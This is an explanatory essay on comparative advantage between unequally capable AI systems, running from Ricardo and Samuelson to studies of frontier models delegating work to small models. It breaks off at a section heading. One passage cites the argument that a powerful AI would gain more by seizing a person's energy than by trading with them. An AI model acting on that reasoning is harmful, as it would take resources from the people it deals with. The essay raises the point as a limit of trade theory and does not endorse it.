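# Comparative advantage and gains from trade among unequally capable AI systems

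## How trade can pay when one side is better at everything

Comparative advantage is the economic principle that explains how two parties can both gain from specialising and trading even when one of them is better at producing everything. The English economist David Ricardo gave the best-known example in 1817, with two countries and two goods, and economists have taught it ever since as the basic case for international trade. The same reasoning applies to two workers, two firms or two computer programs, as long as each has limited capacity and more than one use for it.

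AI systems are an obvious place to apply the principle because their abilities are so unequal. A frontier model is one of the most capable and most expensive AI models available at a given time; a small model is weaker and much cheaper to run. The frontier model may well be better at every task both can do, and a future system might be better than people at everything people do. The short essay *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* argues against some who have taken Ricardo's result as a reason to trust powerful AI. They reason that if a stronger party gains by trading with a weaker one, it has a reason to deal with small models or with people instead of replacing them, merging with them or taking what they have. How reassuring this is depends on the assumptions behind the arithmetic.

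### Cloth and wine

In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo supposed that England needed 100 men working for a year to make a certain amount of cloth, and 120 to make a certain amount of wine. Portugal needed 90 men for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine.

Portugal needs less labour than England to make both cloth and wine. It is usually said to have an absolute advantage in both, meaning it produces more of each from the same amount of input. If absolute advantage decided where people make things, England would have nothing to sell to Portugal.

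Comparative advantage depends on opportunity cost, which is what a producer gives up by using its limited capacity for one thing instead of its best alternative. The 80 men who make Portugal's unit of wine could have made about 0.89 units of cloth, while England's 120 winemakers could have made 1.2. Portugal therefore gives up less cloth for each unit of wine. England gives up less wine for each unit of cloth, 0.83 units compared with Portugal's 1.125. A party has a comparative advantage in whatever it produces at the lower opportunity cost, regardless of who is better at it in absolute terms, so Portugal has one in wine and England has one in cloth. With two parties and two goods, each side has a comparative advantage in something unless their opportunity costs are identical.

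The terms of trade are the price at which the parties exchange. Here, any price between 0.89 and 1.2 units of cloth for a unit of wine leaves both countries better off than making everything at home. Suppose they swap one unit for one. England trades cloth that took 100 men to make for wine that would have taken 120, saving the labour of 20. Portugal trades wine that took 80 men to make for cloth that would have taken 90, saving the labour of 10. Such savings are gains from trade, the extra that the parties have together because they specialise and exchange instead of each working alone.

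Ricardo did not do that last sum. The economist Piero Sraffa did it in 1930, according to Morales Meoqui (2023), who argues that economists have misread the example since the middle of the nineteenth century. On this reading, the four numbers are the labour needed to produce the quantities actually traded, not costs per unit, and Ricardo used them only to show that labour does not determine prices between countries as it roughly does within one. Portugal need not have been the more productive country, since Ricardo's figures include the labour that went into tools and materials. Scholars of Ricardo generally accept the point about quantities traded, but the rest is more contentious. The arithmetic holds whatever Ricardo meant by it.

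Ricardo also applied the argument to individuals, in a footnote to the same passage. Two men can make both shoes and hats, and one is better by a fifth at hats and by a third at shoes. Ricardo asks whether both would benefit if the better man made only shoes and the other only hats. They would, but only slightly. Suppose the weaker man can make 15 hats or 15 pairs of shoes in a month, and the stronger 18 hats or 20 pairs. To make one hat, the weaker man gives up one pair of shoes and the stronger gives up 1.11 pairs. If both had been dividing their time evenly, specialising lets them make about 5 per cent more shoes with no fewer hats. The size of the gain comes from the difference between these two opportunity costs, and the stronger man's being better at both trades adds nothing to it.

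### Two models with a hundred hours each

The gap can be much wider between AI models. Suppose a frontier model and a small model each have their own operator and 100 hours of running time. Both can write plans for code and run tests on existing code. In an hour, the frontier model can write 10 plans or run 20 tests, while the small model can write 1 plan or run 10 tests. The frontier model is ten times as fast at planning and twice as fast at testing, so it has an absolute advantage in both.

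The frontier model can write 10 plans or run 20 tests in an hour, so it gives up 2 test runs for each plan it writes. The small model gives up 10. The frontier model therefore has the comparative advantage in plans, and the small model has it in tests.

| | Frontier side: plans | Frontier side: test runs | Small side: plans | Small side: test runs | Total plans | Total test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
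| Each alone, hours split evenly | 500 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 | 550 | 1,500 |
| Specialised, before exchange | 750 | 500 | 0 | 1,000 | 750 | 1,500 |
| After exchange at 5 test runs per plan | 650 | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 750 | 1,500 |

In the second row, the small model runs tests for all of its 100 hours, while the frontier model spends 75 hours on plans and 25 on tests. Together they complete the same number of test runs as before and write 200 more plans. For each hour the small model moves from planning to testing, it writes 1 fewer plan and completes 10 more test runs. Those test runs would have taken the frontier model half an hour, which it can now use to write 5 plans. The net gain is 4 plans for each hour moved, and the small model moves 50 hours.

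So far only the frontier operator has the extra plans, so the two operators have to trade for both to gain. The frontier operator will not accept fewer than 2 test runs for a plan, because its model can do 2 more test runs by making one fewer plan. The small model's operator will not give more than 10. Any rate in between benefits both. At 5 test runs per plan, the small model's operator trades 500 test runs for 100 plans and ends up with 100 plans and 500 test runs, 50 more plans than the small model produced alone. The frontier operator ends up 150 plans ahead.

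More generally, if each plan trades for *p* test runs, the small side gains 500/*p* − 50 plans and the frontier side gains 250 − 500/*p*, so the total gain is always 200 plans. The small side gets the whole gain when *p* is 2, the frontier side gets it when *p* is 10, and they split it equally when *p* is about 3.3.

Where the price settles in that range depends on competition. *The Ricardian Model*, an encyclopedia essay (Deardorff 2007), describes two possible outcomes when many sellers compete on each side. Either both countries specialise completely and both gain, or one country keeps producing both goods and is left no better or worse off by trade. The frontier model in the example is in the position of that last country, because the small model cannot carry out all 1,500 test runs and the frontier model must do some itself. If there were a thousand such pairs with competing operators,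 and a plan sold for 5 test runs, an hour of planning would buy a frontier operator 50 test runs, compared with 20 from running the tests directly. Every frontier operator would want to buy test runs and there would be too few for sale, so they would bid against one another until a plan fetched only 2. The whole gain would then go to the owners of the weaker models. A price of 5 therefore has to come from bargaining between two parties without rivals.

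### When the gains shrink and when they vanish

How a model's improvement affects the trade depends on the direction of the improvement. Suppose first that the frontier model becomes a hundred times faster at both kinds of work. It still gives up 2 test runs for each plan, so the gap in opportunity cost is unchanged and the gain is still 200 plans. But that gain is now about 0.4 per cent on top of some 50,000 plans, down from 36 per cent on top of 550. The small model's capacity sets the absolute size of the trade, so that size stays the same however strong the frontier model gets, while the trade matters less and less to the stronger side.

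If the frontier model gets faster only at tests, reaching 50 test runs an hour, it gives up 5 test runs for each plan and the possible gain falls to 50 plans. At 100 test runs an hour, it gives up 10 for each plan, the same as the small model, so rearranging the work produces nothing extra. The frontier model is then ten times as good as the small model at both tasks. At 200 test runs an hour, there are gains again, but with the roles reversed, so the small model should write the plans even though it is bad at them.

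Ricardo had described all of this in his example of cloth and wine. If the English found a better way to make wine, he wrote, "the trade must immediately cease", and with a large enough improvement the two countries might swap occupations. "Immediately" is too strong given his labour figures, since a slight improvement would only narrow the gap in opportunity costs. The labour England needed to make its wine would have to fall from 120 men to about 89 before those costs matched. Portugal would still need only 80 men, but it would have no customer for its wine. Ricardo added that Portugal would end up producing less cloth and wine combined.

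Nearly two centuries later, the American economist Paul Samuelson examined that loss in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (2004). He disputed other economists' claim that free trade must raise a rich country's total income whatever its partners become good at. His counterexample has an America of 100 workers and a China of 1,000. An American worker can make 2 units of good 1 or 1/2 a unit of good 2, while a Chinese worker can make 1/20 of a unit of good 1 or 1/5 of a unit of good 2. Everyone spends half their income on each good, so Samuelson measures real income as the square root of the product of the two quantities. Without trade, real income per head is 0.5 in America and 0.05 in China. With trade, America makes only good 1, China makes only good 2, and both figures double.

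If China then invents something that quadruples its output of good 2, which it already exports, that good becomes cheaper and incomes in both countries double again, provided demand is fairly elastic. If buyers want little more of good 2 when its price falls, China can lose from its own invention. But if the invention instead raises a Chinese worker's output of good 1 from 1/20 to 8/10, a unit of good 2 costs 4 units of good 1 in both countries, so trade stops. American income per head falls from 1.0 back to 0.5 and stays there, though American workers are as productive as before. Chinese income doubles, so the world as a whole is richer.

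When its trade with the frontier model ends, the small model is in the same position as America in Samuelson's example. The frontier model has become good at what the small model used to sell, and the small model's operator goes from 100 plans and 500 test runs back to 50 plans and 500 test runs. It makes no difference that the stronger partner improved here, while the weaker one improved in Samuelson's example, because the result depends only on the ratios.

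The harm can occur even if trade continues. In an appendix, Samuelson adds a third good, which both countries make at first. China doubles its productivity in that good and takes over all production of it. America then imports more than before and loses about 21 per cent of its income. Samuelson did not argue for protectionism from these results, and he warned that countries trying to defend themselves often only do themselves further damage.

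But two-party examples exaggerate the danger when there are other partners to trade with. In *The Global Welfare Impact of China*, Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang (2014) tested Samuelson's conjecture in a model of 75 economies and 19 manufacturing sectors. They compared two futures with the same average growth in Chinese productivity. In the first, every sector improved at the same rate. In the second, China caught up fastest in its weakest sectors and so came to resemble the rich countries. Other countries gained more in the second future, by 0.42 per cent on average against 0.01 per cent in the first, although Samuelson's reasoning suggests it should have been worse for them.

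The reason is that when there are many suppliers, the effect on a buyer depends mainly on how much one supplier resembles the weighted average of all the others, and hardly at all on how alike any two parties are. China already resembled that average. It was good at making things like clothing, which many countries make well, and weak in sectors such as computing machinery, in which few countries were strong. The finding therefore depends on China's particular position, and convergence can still cause losses elsewhere. *The Evolution of Comparative Advantage* (Levchenko and Zhang, 2011) estimated that welfare in the median country would be 1.6 per cent higher if countries had kept their comparative advantages from the 1960s while growing at the same average rate. For AI, these results suggest that a small model with a single customer is exposed to the full loss in Samuelson's example. In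 a market of many models, the greatest risk to a small model's operator comes from improvements that make its speciality common.

### What the argument takes for granted

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam once challenged Samuelson to name a proposition in the social sciences that was both true and non-trivial. Morales Meoqui recounts that Samuelson settled on comparative advantage some thirty years later, and remarked that a mathematician would need no persuading of its logical truth. The conclusion does follow logically from the premises, but whether the premises hold for a given pair of parties is a question of fact. DeLong's (2017) lecture slides, *Comparative Advantage*, list half a dozen premises for Ricardo's original version, several of them about gold and money. Five premises matter for unequal AI systems.

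Trade pays only if capacity is limited on both sides. A May 2026 Econlib essay gives the example of a master weaver in Lancashire around 1800 who is better than the apprentice at everything, including winding bobbins, but winds none because every hour of winding is an hour away from the loom. For an AI system, the scarce resource is compute, the computing capacity it runs on. If the frontier model had hours to spare, it could run all the tests itself and still write as many plans, so there would be no gain from using the small model.

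The case for trade also assumes that each party keeps its own resources. In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. Both gain if the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers. But the AI would gain far more by seizing the person's energy, because it could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the person spent on one. Ricardo's argument doesn't address this possibility, since it compares trading only with working alone.

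The argument also requires that resources cannot move from one party to the other by consent, and in software they often can. To match what the two models produce together, 750 plans and 1,500 test runs, the frontier model would need 150 hours on its own. If the hardware that runs the small model for 100 hours could run the frontier model for more than 50, somebody who owned both would get more work done by switching the small model off. If it could run the frontier model for only 10, they would get more done by keeping the small model. The case for the small model therefore depends on how little hardware it needs. Ricardo also relied on a barrier to moving resources, and said that if capital and labour moved freely it would be advantageous to make both the wine and the cloth in Portugal.

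The example also leaves out transaction costs, which are the time and effort any real exchange takes to find a partner, explain the job, bargain, check the result and enforce the deal. The gain of 200 plans is worth 20 hours of the original frontier model's time, which leaves plenty of time for explaining and checking. For the model that is a hundred times faster, the same 200 plans are worth only 12 minutes. If briefing the small model and reading its results take 15 minutes of the faster model's time, the trade is not worth making, even though the opportunity costs are unchanged.

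Finally, either side may decline to trade, which ensures that neither ends up worse off than it would be alone. This guarantee compares trade only with being alone. Samuelson's America ends up exactly where it would have been without trade, but with half of what it had grown used to. The guarantee also assumes that each party can decide as a unit. *When Autarky Trumps Free and Costless Trade* (Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy, 2025) gives an example of what can happen when a party can't. It uses Paul Krugman's 1979 model, in which countries trade because larger production runs are cheaper and people like variety, not because of comparative advantage. If one country's productivity is low enough, the more productive one would be better off without trade. Its households each freely choose to buy small amounts of foreign goods that bring them little benefit, and together these purchases drive out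 domestic products that people valued more. The weaker country gains. The result depends on each product having a price above which nobody buys it, and it disappears under the form of demand most common in trade models.

### Shares, incomes and places in the trade

Even where all five conditions hold, they do not determine how the gain is divided. In the two-model example, a split of 199 plans to 1 is as consistent with Ricardo's theory as an even split. Markets have no tendency towards equality that would correct this. DeLong points out that a competitive market behaves as though it were maximising a weighted sum of everybody's wellbeing, with weights that rise with wealth. On one common assumption about how much people value extra money, someone with twice the wealth counts twice as much. A party can also gain without everyone within it gaining. Samuelson conceded that the winners inside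 a country may gain enough to compensate the losers, but asked why the losers should accept this as an answer when nobody has shown that the compensation is paid.

The weaker side's income may also be too low to live on. If a person took the small model's place, a hundred hours of testing at a price of 5 would yield goods worth 1,000 test runs, compared with 750 without trade. If food and rent for the period cost the equivalent of 1,200, the person would gain from trade but still be unable to afford both. Samuelson's calculation also sets no floor under wages. He assumes that wages fall until everyone has work, so his workers never lose their jobs in the long run, and the American loss consists entirely of lower wages.

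The frontier model in the example still spends a quarter of its time running tests because its partner is too small to supply what both of them need, whereas textbook diagrams usually show each country making a single good. Cheng, Sachs and Yang find in *An Inframarginal Analysis of the Ricardian Model* that when one country still makes both goods, it would impose a tariff, while the fully specialised country prefers free trade. Under free trade, the country making both goods gains nothing from the exchange, as in the bidding among frontier operators, and a tariff can move the price in its favour.

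With more than two parties, it is also uncertain whether each one will get to trade. Cheng and colleagues show, in a three-country version of their model, that one country may be left out altogether if it has no comparative advantage relative to the other two or if exchange with it is too costly. Similarly, two small AI models with the same opportunity costs have no basis for trading with each other, and a frontier operator who needs only one of them can leave the other without a customer.

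## A frontier model that hands work to a small one

Software developers already run strong and weak AI models in pairs, much like the plan-writing and test-running models in the earlier example, although usually one customer pays for both. They do it because AI agents are expensive. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a search or a test run, reads the output and chooses its next step. At every step, the model rereads its whole context, meaning the task, its own earlier steps and everything the tools have returned. If an agent takes a hundred steps, the customer pays for a hundred prompts, each longer than the last. Providers heavily discount text the model has just read, but they still charge for it.

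Legwork, such as finding the right file or rerunning the tests, fills much of the context. Gu and Lin (2026) asked in *Delegent* whether a small model could take it over without making the result worse.

### How Delegent divides the work

Delegent is a harness, which is software that runs a model in a loop and connects it to tools. Gu and Lin built it on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The frontier model receives the task and stays in charge of it. When it needs information, such as which functions load a module, it writes a brief and starts a subagent, which is a second loop with an empty context. The harness sends every call from the main loop to the frontier model and every call from a subagent to a small model on the user's graphics processor. The small model searches the code, reads the files, runs the tests and writes a report.

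Only that report enters the frontier model's context. The frontier model checks any fact its fix depends on, then writes the code itself. On search questions, the small model returns an answer with quotations, and the harness looks up each quotation in the cited document. Neither model needs training for this. A short instruction tells the frontier model that its own steps are the expensive ones, and that it should delegate investigation and verification, make the code changes itself, and ask for reports of at most 150 words.

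The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol as the frontier model, with two smaller models as helpers. Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size) and needs a workstation, while MiniCPM5-2B has 2 billion and fits on a laptop. On 50 tasks from DeepSWE, a set of long software engineering jobs, Sol alone solved 29 at $2.11 a task. It also solved 29 with the 27B helper, at $0.70 a task, and solved 30 with the 2B helper, at $0.71 a task. On 694 search questions, Sol answered 663 correctly both alone and with the 27B helper, but using the helper cost 41 per cent as much.

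Neither helper could have replaced Sol. When Gu and Lin gave the small models 30 DeepSWE tasks to do alone, the 27B model solved 5 and the 2B model solved none.

These costs exclude the small model. At a commercial host's prices, the 27B model adds about ten cents to a DeepSWE task, which brings the total to 38 per cent of the cost of using Sol alone. Delegation also increased the median time for a DeepSWE task from 25 minutes to 38.

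Delegation saves more when there is more legwork to hand over. On coding tasks that Sol could finish alone in fewer than 25 calls, delegation cut the typical cost only to about 60 per cent of its original level, and 11 per cent of those tasks cost more than before. On tasks of more than 200 calls, the cost fell to about a quarter, and delegation never cost more. Somebody has to write the brief and read the report however small the job is, so this looks like an ordinary transaction cost. The pattern was similar on search tasks. When Sol had a command that returned only the matching lines of a document, there was less reading to hand over, and its cost fell to 63 per cent. When the search engine returned whole documents, the cost fell to between a quarter and a third.

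How much a model saves by delegating also depends on how it works. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 plans before it acts and takes 18 turns on a DeepSWE task where Sol takes 84. It has less routine work to delegate, and its cost fell only to 69 per cent of its original level.

### How much the small helper adds

Comparing Delegent with Sol alone makes the small model look better than it is. By default, Claude Code already gives subtasks to other copies of the same model. Without Delegent, Sol started subagents on 98 per cent of the DeepSWE tasks, and they accounted for 53 per cent of its bill. Gu and Lin therefore varied the instruction and the helper separately.

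| Helpers | With the instruction? | Tasks solved, of 50 | Sol's bill, including copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of Sol | No | 29 | 100% |
| Copies of Sol | Yes | 34 | 60% |
| 27B model | No | 28 | 55% |
| 27B model | Yes | 29 | 33% |
| 2B model | No | 22 | 51% |
| 2B model | Yes | 30 | 34% |

The instruction alone cut the bill by 40 percentage points. Replacing the copies with the 27B model cut it by another 27 points, or about 22 if the user pays a host for the small model. So most of the saving came from dividing the work sensibly, and Sol's customer could have had that part of the saving without a weaker model.

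The copies of Sol also solved five more tasks than the 27B helper did. With single runs on 50 tasks, this could be luck, and Gu and Lin claim only that delegation does no harm compared with Sol alone. The copies cost about $0.46 more per task than the 27B helper at a host's price, or $23 over 50 tasks. If the difference is real, each extra solution cost about $4.60, and the copies are a better buy for the many users who value a solved task at more than that.

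Plain software can sometimes do the helper's job. *TurnCost* (2026) compared two ways of shortening long tool outputs before the main model reads them: having a weaker model condense them and simply cutting them off. In all twenty comparisons, the costs of the two methods differed by at most 0.17 percentage points. The comparison covers only cost, and condensing text is a much narrower job than investigating a repository. But it does show that part of the saving from using a weaker model comes from the main model reading less.

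The weaker model's task matters more than its strength. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), teams had to reconstruct a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not look inside. The lead was GPT-5.6 Sol, an older version of Sol, and the helpers were either further copies of it or GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model. Efficiency was measured as the improvement in score over a single agent, divided by the extra cost. When helpers did the planning, which here mostly meant probing the program to learn how it behaved, each extra $100 raised the score by 51 points with Luna helpers and 3.8 points with Sol helpers. When Luna helpers wrote the code instead, each extra $100 lowered the score by 12 points, because Sol had to fit together code that was worse than its own.

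This agrees with Delegent, where the 2B model did damage only when no instruction reserved the main coding tasks for Sol. The right division of work still depends on the job. On a second benchmark, which supplied the program's layout in advance, planning was no longer the bottleneck and helpers were most useful for writing code. Cheap helpers could not make up for a weak lead model, and a mid-range model with Luna helpers scored about 10 per cent below Sol working alone.

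### Handing over a job halfway

In Delegent the frontier model never gives up control. *AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead studied jobs that one model starts and another finishes, with handovers from weak to strong and from strong to weak. The second model received either the whole history in its context or a log file that it could search when needed. It always inherited the files as the first model had left them.

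Letting the cheap model start and calling in the expensive one when things got difficult saved little. On DeepSWE, Qwen3.8-27B did the first 30 per cent of its usual run, then GPT-5.6 Sol took over with the log file. The pair solved 70.8 per cent of the tasks, compared with 68.1 per cent for Sol alone, but cost only 6 per cent less, even with Qwen's share counted as free. With Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as the finisher, the pair solved 62 per cent at $4.45 a task using the log file, and 47.8 per cent at $7.77 with the full history in the context. Kimi alone solved 73.5 per cent at $4.73.

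Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, looked more closely at why. They ran 58,000 attempts to repair real software faults, switching models at seven different points. When Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its full history to the stronger Opus 4.7, the pair repaired 69.2 per cent of the faults at $1.61 each. Opus alone repaired 79.2 per cent at $0.72. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus would have cost only $0.90, including the money already spent on Haiku, so Opus did better without Haiku's unfinished work.

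Part of the trouble is that each of Opus's later steps cost 2.2 times as much with the full history in its context as with a summary written by Haiku. The history also seems to mislead the stronger model. When Ganz and colleagues deleted it and kept only the edited files, accuracy rose to 72.4 per cent for the Claude pair, and from 67.5 to 79.7 per cent for a pair of GPT models. Both pairs were still less accurate than their stronger model working alone.

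The history is useful in the other direction, when Opus starts and Haiku finishes. That pair repaired 65.6 per cent of the faults at $0.51 each, compared with 54.6 per cent at $0.41 for Haiku alone. Deleting Opus's history lowered the repair rate to 60.9 per cent, and Haiku had to take more steps. This asymmetry reverses in conversations where the requirements arrive bit by bit and no model can solve the task until the last one is known. There, passing the job up to the stronger Claude model closed 86 per cent of the quality gap between the two, while passing it down closed only 31 per cent.

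For ordinary coding jobs, Li and colleagues found that a handover from the strong model to the small one tends to work once there is a substantial draft, some test or inspection has given feedback on it, and the remaining work is mostly local repair or checking. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model, AgentBaton, to read the work as it proceeds and detect that point. Across 11 pairs of models and two benchmarks, it reduced cost by an average of 65.9 per cent. Accuracy improved or fell by less than 5 per cent of its original level in 12 of the 22 settings, and fell by more in the other ten.

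The 65.9 per cent figure is calculated as if any model that can run on the user's own hardware were free, although the hardware and electricity cost money. This convention seems to make little difference, since the ten settings in which a more expensive model handed over to Luna, a cloud model with a price, still average a saving of about 64 per cent. The choice of comparison matters more. Sol handing over to Qwen solved 60.2 per cent of the DeepSWE tasks at $1.02 each, which is 81 per cent cheaper than Sol alone. But Luna alone also solved 60.2 per cent, at $0.40 each, so someone with access to Luna would have no reason to use that pair.

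Other pairs did better than either member alone. Claude Opus 5 solved 67.3 per cent by itself and Luna solved 60.2 per cent, but when Opus handed over to Luna, the pair solved 76.1 per cent at less than a third of the cost of Opus alone. The higher score is hard to explain if Luna was only a cheaper substitute for Opus, and it is the closest these results come to showing a gain from combining different abilities.

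Models are not good at deciding when to delegate. Li and colleagues tried telling the strong model to hand over when the job was ready. Kimi K3 never did so in 113 tasks, another model did so in 6, and Sol did so every time but saved only about 30 per cent. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of AI agents on accounting work, Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89 per cent of its runs, but the harness in which it did so changed its score by less than one percentage point. How often a model delegates is therefore weak evidence that delegating is worthwhile.

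### Letting the small model lead

A weak model can also keep the job and consult a stronger one. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a tool the company released for this in April 2026. A cheaper model, Sonnet or Haiku, runs the task from start to finish and decides when to consult the stronger Opus. Opus reads the relevant context and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, typically in 400 to 700 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge). It never calls a tool. Opus has to read another model's history here too, but only occasionally, and the cheaper model continues the work.

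With Opus 4.6 as its adviser, Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 percentage points higher on a multilingual coding benchmark than it did alone, at 11.9 per cent lower cost per task. Anthropic had Sonnet reason at length before acting only when it worked alone, so some of the saving may not be due to the advice. All runs on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, had this reasoning switched off. Haiku's score on that test rose from 19.7 to 41.2 per cent with an adviser. This was still 29 per cent below Sonnet's score, but Haiku with the adviser cost 85 per cent less than Sonnet.

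A user could also run the strong model at lower effort. Recent models have a setting that controls how much they reason and do before they answer. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* recommends starting with the most capable model and turning its effort down, and says that stronger models at lower effort "can sometimes be more efficient than smaller models". A stronger model may cost more per token but less per task, because it needs fewer turns to get the task right. Anthropic sells all of these models and gives no measurements for this claim, and the curves on the page are illustrative. The page does report that a newer pair, Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its adviser, comes within 10 per cent of Fable 5's score on a coding benchmark at 63 per cent of the price.

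If Anthropic is right, the small model can lose the one advantage it seemed certain to have. Li and colleagues tested something close to this by running several models at each of their effort settings, both alone and with a handover. The best single model, Opus 5, solved 75.2 per cent of the DeepSWE tasks at $8.90 per task. Kimi K3 handing over to Luna solved 79.6 per cent at $1.60 per task. In that test at least, no single model at any effort setting solved as many tasks as this pair.

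*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for agents that use small models by default and large ones sparingly. Most of the calls an agent makes are narrow and repetitive, such as filling in a form for a tool or summarising one kind of document, and don't need a model that can converse about anything. Serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. A developer can also log an agent's calls, group them by type and train a small specialist for each group in a few GPU-hours.

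One objection is that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. Belcak and colleagues reply that further training on one task can close the gap, and that agents break problems into pieces too simple for the difference to matter. Another objection is that the large model may be cheaper per token, because a provider can keep one general model busy more easily than dozens of specialists. Belcak and colleagues consider this objection unresolved.

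Delegent partly supports Belcak and colleagues. On a DeepSWE task the 27B model made 82 calls and Sol about 47, so the small model handled most of them. But Sol led, and the 27B model solved only a sixth of the tasks without it. AgentBaton, which shares three authors with the position paper, found that strong models should usually go first. Both studies used general-purpose small models, whereas Belcak and colleagues have trained specialists in mind, so neither result refutes their argument. Such a specialist would take over routine calls from the large model entirely, so in this case the stronger model faces replacement.

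### One agent or several on the same budget

Teams of agents usually cost more to run than a single agent, which makes their successes hard to interpret. The all-Sol teams that Samway and colleagues tested scored higher than Sol alone but cost three to seven times as much. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proposes comparing a team with the best single agent at the same total cost, and counting every message twice, since one agent writes it and another reads it.

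There is a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, call the correct answer *Y*, everything the single agent can see *C*, and the messages that pass between the members of a team *M*. Since the team computes *M* from *C*, the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than *C* does:

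*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

The single agent could write the same messages to itself and then apply any method of answering from them, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the lowest achievable from the messages alone. This assumes that the single agent makes full use of what it sees. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered contexts, and when that happens we can no longer use the inequality to determine which arrangement is better.

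Tran and Kiela then gave single agents and five kinds of team the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require several facts in sequence. The single agent was best or indistinguishable from the best at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for any real reasoning. At 500 tokens, for example, it averaged 39 per cent correct, compared with 38 for a pair of debating agents and 37.6 for a chain of agents. These questions are short compared with software engineering tasks, so the single agent had little chance to lose track of the task.

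Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested longer jobs in 260 combinations of model, task and team design, again with matched computing budgets. The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate inquiries, the best kind of team did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse, by between 39 and 70 per cent. To make an item there, an agent looks up the recipe, places the ingredients and crafts the item. A team split this between one agent for the recipe, one for the inventory and one for the crafting, and used up its budget on messages about unnecessary work.

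Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of a task. They made this the title of the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). They used models at most about as strong as GPT-5, and today's models are well above the threshold on many of the same tasks. But their statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in results, so the threshold is better treated as a tendency than a rule. Opus 5.5 solved 34 of the 50 DeepSWE tasks (68 per cent) alone, yet it averaged 38 with a small helper.

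*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) tries to reconcile these findings. In its model, a single agent has a penalty that grows as its context fills up, and a team incurs a fixed penalty *h* for each handover. Splitting the work can help only if *A*, the total penalty that a fresh agent would avoid, is greater than *h*, and then only when the job is long enough. If the context penalty never grows, the single agent always does at least as well as the team, which is the case that Tran and Kiela's proof covers. Delegent's cost savings follow the same pattern, as they were small on short jobs and large on long ones.

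The teams in these equal-budget comparisons are mostly copies of one model. Copies have identical opportunity costs, so when such a team wins, the gain must come from something other than comparative advantage, such as shorter contexts or pursuing several lines of inquiry at once. The copies of Sol that cut Delegent's bill to 60 per cent gained this way.

### Whether this is Ricardian trade

The remaining saving, from 60 per cent to 33, does come from the difference between the models, but it has a simpler explanation than Ricardo's. Sol charges $2 for a million tokens of new input and $10 for a million tokens of output. A host of the 27B model charges about 4 cents and $1.25 for the same amounts. If we count money as the input, the small model has an absolute advantage in test runs because it produces them for less. Each model is the cheaper source of something, which is enough to explain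 why a buyer would use both.

The small model would be in the position of Ricardo's weaker party only if it cost more than Sol for every subtask it could do. A customer who could buy as much of Sol as they liked would then stop using the small model, whatever the cost ratios between tasks. Delegent and AgentBaton don't test that case. They show that a weaker model is worth using while it is cheaper, and a fall in frontier model prices could end that advantage.

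Frontier capacity is limited for some users. Gu and Lin mention subscribers who exhaust their quota and have to wait until it resets. Some of them may also own a workstation that cannot run a frontier model. Both resources are then fixed and neither can do the other's job, which is much closer to the case of England and Portugal. The 2B model solves no DeepSWE tasks alone, so an hour it spends searching code has an opportunity cost of zero solved tasks, and its comparative advantage in searching is as large as possible. At Delegent's rates, Sol would solve about 27 tasks alone on a quota worth $100 of its time, and about 82 with the 27B model's help. The owner could still run something else on the workstation, but not a frontier model.

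Even then, one person decides who does what. Sol and its helper have no terms of trade, and neither can refuse. They are more like two departments of a company, and *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) treats them that way, counting repeated context and the effort of keeping agents synchronised as transaction costs inside a firm.

The people and companies behind the models do exchange money, and nearly all of the gain goes to the customer. On a DeepSWE task with a hosted 27B helper, the customer saves about $1.30, the host receives $0.10, and OpenAI receives $0.70 instead of $2.11. In the earlier example, competition favoured the owners of the weaker models because test runs were scarce. Here, hosts have little power to raise the price because the small model's weights are public and anyone with suitable hardware can serve it. The company that sells the stronger model is worse off unless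 it can sell the freed capacity to somebody else.

When a customer hires an agent without seeing which model it uses, the agent's owner becomes a second party with its own interests. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models an agent that chooses between a cheap model and an expensive one and decides how many tokens to spend. The customer sees only the quality of the result, so the contract can reward quality but cannot specify the model. Under a badly designed contract, the owner may use the small model where the customer would have wanted the large one, and keep the savings. The customer and the owner are in conflict over a hidden choice of tools, and the small model is still only one of those tools.

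## Stronger and weaker agents bargaining in one market

When two people each send an AI agent to trade for them, the agents must agree on a price, which isn't necessary when one customer pays for both models, as with Delegent. In the example of plans and test runs, a wide range of prices left both operators better off, so the owner of the better bargainer may end up with most of the gain. Several experiments have measured this, one of them with people's real belongings.

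### A market run by Claude agents

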